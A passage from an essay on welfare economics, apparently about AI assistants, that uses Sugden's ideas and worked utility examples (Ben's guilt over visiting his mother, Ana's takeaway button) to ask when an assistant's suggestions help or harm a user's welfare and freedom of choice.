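where f measures how much he enjoys an option, g measures how virtuous it is, and α measures how guilty he feels about falling short. Suppose Ben plans to spend Sunday resting, with f = 5 and g = 0, and the assistant points out that he could visit his mother, with f = 2 and g = 4. If α is 1, resting is now worth only 5 − 4 = 1, so he makes the visit and ends up with 2. He has chosen correctly and is 3 units worse off than if the assistant had kept quiet. As with the man who shared his prize out of guilt, strong enough guilt would make Ben always pick the most virtuous option, so nobody could detect the loss by watching him.

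Most people would want the assistant to mention the visit anyway. Respecting Ben's freedom to choose can matter more than sparing him guilt, which supports Sugden's view. The robust rule can account for this only if the models of Ben's preferences give weight to that freedom.

Objections about temptation are harder for Sugden to answer. In his response to critics, he imagines people in a small town who wish they could stay away from a new hypermarket but can't resist its prices. He admits that he has said relatively little about such cases and may have been too casual in doubting that people often recognise their own lack of self-control.

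The robust rule doesn't resolve Ana's case either. The assistant can't add a button to a screen that lacks one, because she may be easily tempted, and it can't remove an existing button, because she may like takeaways. It could ask her, but she may refuse the button at breakfast and request it at eight in the evening. Asking her which answer should count would only produce another answer of the same kind, as Bernheim and Rangel argue about choices between choices.
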